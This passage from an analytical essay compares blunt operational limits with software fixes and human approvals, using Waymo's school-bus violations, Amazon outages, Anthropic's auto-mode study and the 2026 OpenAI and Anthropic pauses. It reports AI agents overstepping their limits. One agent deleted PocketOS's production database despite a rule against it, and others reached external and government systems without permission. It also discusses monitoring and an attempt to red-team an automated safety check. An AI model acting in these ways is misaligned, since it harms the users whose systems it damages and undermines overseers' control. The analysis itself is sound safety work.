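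The district stressed that five violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure it that the updates were in place. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the update did not reach the last cars until the 17th. Some or all of the cars involved in those five violations may therefore still have been running the old software, which makes the violations weaker evidence against the update than they seemed.

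Four days after the district's letter, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to, but she did not tell it to stop (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined the district's request. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company said the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

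The limit and the update differ mainly in how much Waymo had to know for each to work. An update works only if engineers have found every cause of the problem. A car that is parked at 7:30 in the morning can't pass a school bus, whatever is wrong with its software. The district also wouldn't have needed to trust Waymo's diagnosis, because anyone in Austin could see whether the cars were on the road.

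The limit could also, in principle, have led to more injuries than it prevented. It covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, and people who needed a ride would have gone with human drivers instead. By Waymo's figures, reported in Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Two independent analyses, by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI*, support the general claim that Waymo's cars are safer.

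This is a good argument against a long or general suspension, but it is less persuasive against keeping about 200 cars in one city away from school buses for a few weeks. Waymo also had less disruptive options. Koopman suggests avoiding bus stops at their scheduled times, which school districts publish, or treating every stopped school bus as though children were boarding. He adds in a second essay, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. Any of these would have protected the children while leaving most of the service running.

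Koopman's general rule is that in any given situation a robotaxi should drive "at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver". One reader objected that a car with a few rare weaknesses might still save many lives overall. That is true, and the rule would be too strict if it required a company to shut down over every weakness. But a company can follow the rule by keeping its cars out of the situations they handle badly. It could keep them away from school buses, for example, because the buses run on a timetable.

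Waymo chose to impose limits of this kind itself the following spring. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars slowed but did not stop for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with an increased risk of flooding (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). This restriction was an interim remedy because Waymo did not yet have a final software remedy.

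Waymo also restricted freeway driving twice, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began to resume it on 25 June, after it had started installing new software. Waymo apparently lifted the first restriction too early, which is a risk when the company that loses money from a limit also decides when to lift it.

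Austin's school district had little power to make Waymo comply. It could ticket Waymo $300 per violation, so the 24 violations it had counted by mid-January would have cost the company at most $7,200. California's DMV, by contrast, held the permits Cruise needed to operate, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request the same day.

### A remote worker answers "No"

Waymo's driverless cars can send questions to people elsewhere. This remote help played a part in a violation on 12 January 2026, nearly two months after the update was complete. The National Transportation Safety Board describes the violation in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

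At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students on the other side of the road. Three cars passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question of whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus.

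The car stopped and stayed still, as the recall intended, until a worker gave it the wrong answer. The Safety Board has not yet explained the mistake, so it is too early to blame the worker, who may have had a poor view or little time. The case differs from Michigan's fraud reviews and the Patriot shootdowns, where people failed to correct a machine's error, because here human confirmation reversed a safe action the software had already taken.

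Waymo could reduce this risk by having the car stay put whenever its own sensors detect flashing red lights, or by having it ask a second worker before it moves. A patch to the car's driving rules would not prevent such a mistake unless it also changed how the car acts on a remote worker's answer. The limit Austin asked for would have prevented it, because 7:55 a.m. fell within the hours when the district wanted no Waymos on the road.

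### More violations after the update

In early December, the district and Waymo tried to solve the problem with four hours of tests in a school parking lot, using two Waymo cars and seven district buses from different manufacturers (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The district's transport director said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. On 25 March another Waymo passed an Austin bus while children were boarding, and the Safety Board added the case to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

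On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It is the same kind of inquiry as the one into Tesla's Autopilot recall and covers nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

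| Who counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's schools | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 violations |
| Austin's schools | Start of school year to mid-January 2026 | 24 violations |
| Atlanta's schools | May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 violations |
| Los Angeles's schools | To January 2026 | None documented |
| NHTSA | Up to the opening of RQ26006 | Most after 17 November 2025; totals confidential |
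| Waymo | March to November 2026 | No citations |

### Why the counts do not settle it

The fact that most of the incidents came after the update doesn't by itself show that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer. Austin's schools were open for about 13 weeks before the update was complete and for about 35 weeks between then and NHTSA's query. If, for example, NHTSA had found 26 incidents in the first period and 35 in the second, most would have come after the update even though the rate had halved from two a week to one. But if all 35 had happened by the end of March, within about 16 school weeks, the rate over those weeks would have been slightly higher than before the update.

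Austin's figures suggest a modest improvement at first. The district counted another five violations between mid-November and mid-January. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, that is roughly one per school week, down from 1.5. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

The number of recorded violations also depends on how closely schools look for them. Austin's school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. But its bus drivers had not reported the Waymos, and the district found the violations only when the Atlanta case prompted it to check its footage, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Education Week reported that Los Angeles had no documented incidents, which could mean that the cars behaved better there or that nobody had filmed them. News coverage gave schools more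 reason to check, which would raise later counts even if the cars had not changed.

Comparisons with human drivers have a similar weakness. Austin records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by drivers of all kinds, so Waymo's share is tiny. Koopman replies that Waymo had only about 200 cars there, so its 24 violations come to 12 per 100 cars, compared with his estimate of about one per 100 for human drivers. But a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than most private cars do. If each Waymo met ten times as many school buses as a private car, most of the gap would disappear. If it met three times as many, Waymo's rate of violations per bus encountered would still be about four times that of human drivers.

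His argument about repeat offences is stronger. About 98 per cent of drivers Austin penalised in the autumn term got no second penalty that term. A human driver can learn from a ticket, but ticketing Waymo has no effect on the road until the company changes its software or where its cars go.

The lack of citations since March is the best evidence in Waymo's favour. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and NHTSA's query. At the winter rate of roughly one violation a week, the district would have recorded about 20, and luck alone is very unlikely to explain a drop to none. Citations are an imperfect measure, since someone has to film the violation and decide to issue a ticket, but Austin at least has the cameras. The drop doesn't show that the recall worked, though, because the cars had the remedy by 17 November and were still passing buses in late March. The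 improvement probably came at least partly from something Waymo changed later.

To judge the recall, NHTSA would need to know, for each version of the software, how many times a Waymo met a stopped school bus with its signals on and how often the car passed it illegally. Waymo presumably has much of this data, since it told TechCrunch that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (*Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*). NHTSA would also need to separate the cases in which a remote worker gave the wrong answer, since those require a different remedy. The rate of illegal passes matters more as the fleet grows. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about five times its present number, and if the rate per encounter stayed the same, those cars would illegally pass roughly five times as many buses.

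## AI agents in 2026: approvals, reduced access and pauses

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools and accounts, so it can run commands, change files and operate other software as well as write text. Its authority depends on its permissions as much as on its instructions. An instruction not to delete anything works only if the model follows it, whereas an account without permission to delete files prevents the agent from deleting them even if the model misunderstands its instructions. Like keeping a robotaxi away from school buses, restricting the account works even if nobody has found the fault in the software.

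### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours in early March 2026. Customers could not pay, see prices or open their accounts. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four severe incidents on the retail site in one week.

Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional. The Financial Times, which obtained his email and a briefing note, reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon's engineers had always reviewed one another's code, but a separate approval for AI-assisted work was new, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter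 for AI-generated code*.

Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said it had since updated its guidance to staff.

The internal documents make it hard to believe that Amazon saw no wider problem. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that one of them originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. In documents obtained by CNBC, Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. But Amazon is better placed than reporters to know what it requires of its engineers. Both accounts could be true if Treadwell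 proposed the sign-off and Amazon never made it compulsory.

Organisations that add a human reviewer usually advertise it, but Amazon denied having done so. Green's worry that human oversight serves to defend a faulty system in public therefore does not fit this case well.

Neither account gives outage figures from before and after the meeting, so the rule's effect is unknown, and Amazon may not have applied it at all. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and a senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date to catch that mistake, which suggests that the rule's effect might have been small. It is also unclear whether a change counts as "AI-assisted" when a person writes it after reading a machine's advice.

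Reviewers would also need time. If six engineers each submitted five AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review took 15 minutes, one senior colleague reviewing them all would need seven and a half hours a day. Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, and PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that the rule would add to the workload of those who remained. Hurried reviewers are more prone to automation bias. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that he objected to "speed for its own sake", not to companies using AI.

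Amazon had a similar argument with the Financial Times about a December 2025 outage at its cloud business, AWS. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and Kiro had deleted and recreated a system, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon tended to describe such cases as problems of access. In March it likewise said its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. If that is right, the better remedy is to limit how far any change can spread, whether a person or an AI agent proposed it.

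### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting the company's live production database. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Car rental firms lost access to bookings and customer records. PocketOS recovered the data two days later.

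The agent had a written rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked it to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The rule was therefore available to the model but did not prevent the violation.

The agent's permissions did not stop it either. It had found an access token, which works like a password for software, on a developer's computer. Railway, which hosted the database, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that this token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers tokens that work only for one project or one environment, such as a test copy, but concedes that its set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

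Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions sent by software through the company's programming interface (API) took effect immediately. Railway's staff knew this. After another customer lost a database through the API on 13 April, an employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only the website.

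After the PocketOS case spread online, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, as it announced in *Changelog #0288* on 1 May 2026. It also delayed the deletion of backups, which had appeared to be deleted with the database. Its only promise about tokens was to review how customers choose them.

### Delaying an action or asking about it

Human approval and delayed deletion both give a person a chance to prevent a mistake, but the mistake is much harder to overlook during a delay. An approval request is a line of text that appears before anything has happened, often while the person is doing other work. With 48 hours to cancel a deletion, the person can see that the website is down. The delay also protects against mistaken deletions by faulty scripts and tired engineers. It resembles the cap on MCAS more than Tesla's warnings, because it limits the damage without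 requiring anyone to be alert at the right moment.

PocketOS complained that Railway's API had not required confirmation. A confirmation step in the API would probably have achieved little, because an agent can type "delete" as easily as a person can. A confirmation request helps only if it goes to a person through a channel the agent does not control.

Even with a delay, the database goes offline, and somebody has to restore it in time. If an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, the window closes at six on Sunday, before the office reopens. The PocketOS outage happened over a weekend. Railway emails customers a link for restoring the data, which should help. The delay can also confuse people. In August 2026 one user saw a deleted volume still on the list, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it (meirelon, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*).

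A more serious limitation is that a delay works only for reversible actions. It suits deletion, but nobody can recall a secret once an agent has published it. Narrower permissions are better for secrets, and they would have been better for PocketOS too. With a token that worked only on a test copy, the agent could not have touched the live database or caused the outage. Railway made the delay automatic, but a customer who picks the broadest token still gives an agent full access to the account.

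### How often people approve

The usual alternative is to make the agent ask before each risky step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to do this by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

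If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 per cent, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out whether users notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Airports use the same method when they insert fake weapons into X-ray images. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, and approving the command did no harm.

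Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

The testers added very little to the automated check, refusing only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. Unlike the child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania, the testers had no information beyond the text of the request.

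They were also working on someone else's project, with nothing of their own at risk. An engineer might read a command more carefully if it would wipe their own company's data. And Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to promote, although it did publish the counts.

Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The ranking could reverse across all sessions if the systems flagged auto-mode sessions more often. For example, if they flagged one manual session in 100 but three auto-mode sessions in 100, serious harm would occur in about six of every 10,000 manual sessions and seven of every 10,000 in auto mode. Users also choose their mode, and those who choose manual approval may do different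 work from those who choose auto mode.

### What replaced the requests

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check lets most actions proceed and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. While auto mode is on, the agent cannot get approval to send code or secrets to outsiders. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

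Auto mode narrows the agent's authority for users who had turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, but widens it for those who read every request. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with the checks off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point loosened them in one of these two ways. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it acknowledged that the change was "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers. At that time, auto mode's check had missed 17 per cent of a set of 52 harmful actions from real sessions, or about nine of them.

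Anthropic has since improved the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company it hired to attack auto mode, found that the share of artificial attacks getting through fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include anything that could delete a database like PocketOS's. Its study suggests that many people will review these changes badly, so limits on the account matter most in those cases.

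There is a commercial argument for asking users for approval less often. According to Anthropic, auto-mode users at companies complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although keen users may be more likely to adopt the mode. Elon Musk made a similar case for letting Tesla drivers text, but Anthropic's case is better because it measured what the human check contributed.

People do scrutinise some requests. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some probably just want the work done another way, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangers they spot. But users see a plan once, before the work starts, and it describes what the agent is trying to achieve. Baum and colleagues' proposal to set an agent's rules in advance relies on the same kind of attention.

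### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

During tests in 2026, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached external computer systems that they had no permission to use, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, both developers stopped some work, then restarted much of it with less access.

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to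 Astra* (2026).

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing its records and found signs of a problem. By the end of August it had restarted them and had turned off internet access by default for such tests, including those of outside partners. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these changes and also reports a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training.

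| What the company stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs able to execute code or use internet tools | From July, with no single end date | More limited code execution, then clearance case by case |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Restarted under new security rules; some smaller runs still on hold on 1 September |
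| Anthropic: cybersecurity evaluations | From 23 July; running again by 31 August | No internet access by default |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most resumed; some still on hold on 31 August |
| Anthropic: live web access in internal evaluations | From October | Off until Anthropic can guarantee control |

The pauses suspended work, and the partial rollback was the reduced access that remained when work resumed. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI also deactivated an internal research model involved in the Hugging Face incident, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. This measure came closer to termination. OpenAI had never planned to release that model, so it lost less by giving it up than it would have by giving up a product.

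### The October cut

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude had taken actions on real websites that it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than those from the summer and said their effects had been minimal.

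Anthropic nevertheless responded more broadly, cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cut applies to all evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). The August default had covered only cybersecurity tests, on the reasonable assumption that those were the most dangerous, but the October cases suggested that ordinary tests needed a limit too.

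Removing live web access from evaluations is easy to understand and does not depend on the model behaving well. But customers' agents use the web, and testing without it gives less information about how an agent will behave there. The limit also applies only to evaluations, and Claude had taken some of the unintended actions while employees were using it for everyday work.

A "guarantee" of control is a very demanding condition if Anthropic means it literally. Outsiders have no agreed test of whether the company has met it.

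### The companies' reasons

OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and because Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the incident, showed signs of being able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own safety framework required stronger safeguards for such a model. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra had reached the company's highest risk level, and planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

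Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that it had paused training environments to gain time to improve monitoring and strengthen isolation. It blamed the summer incidents partly on operational security and partly on the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cutting access addresses the first problem but doesn't make a model less willing to do harm. Anthropic acknowledges this, and so it is also changing how it trains its models.

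Some of the remaining training environments will return only after people have reviewed them. Anthropic has reason to be cautious about this step because it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which left the flaws in training for longer. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss. That should help if the reviewers were careless, but less if they had too many warnings to examine, and Anthropic says that problems had begun to outpace its ability to fix them.

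### Doubts and the pressure to resume

When OpenAI announced its measures in August, it had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, pointed out that this made it difficult to judge whether the new safeguards were adequate. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that closely monitoring what agents do was basic practice. OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its riskiest work closely and was now extending this monitoring to more of its work.

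In mid-August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had already paused some evaluations and training. Readers of the first statement would not have guessed this, but the two statements are compatible because pausing some work on a model is different from pausing the model.

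Some US lawmakers wanted a more drastic power and were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill by early August, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Even with the power to shut down a system, someone would still have to decide when to use it, and the companies' narrower limits would still matter for incidents that fall short of an emergency.

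Both companies had strong financial reasons to resume work. They were preparing to list their shares, and a delay at one could let the other release a better model first. OpenAI said its security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated the new monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Monitoring costs continue after a pause ends, so the temptation to cut back the monitoring will continue too.

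There is some evidence that OpenAI resisted this pressure. It moved safety and alignment research into the new, more secure systems before work with a more direct commercial use. It also kept its largest run on hold for longer than the two-week pause. However, work on customer products continued throughout, and Axios wrote of both companies that "neither is stopping."

Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for tools to coordinate the pace between companies and countries. A shared limit would remove much of the penalty for pausing alone, but someone outside the companies would need to check that they kept to it. In the summer of 2026, each company set its own limits and decided when to lift them, as Waymo had done with freeway driving.
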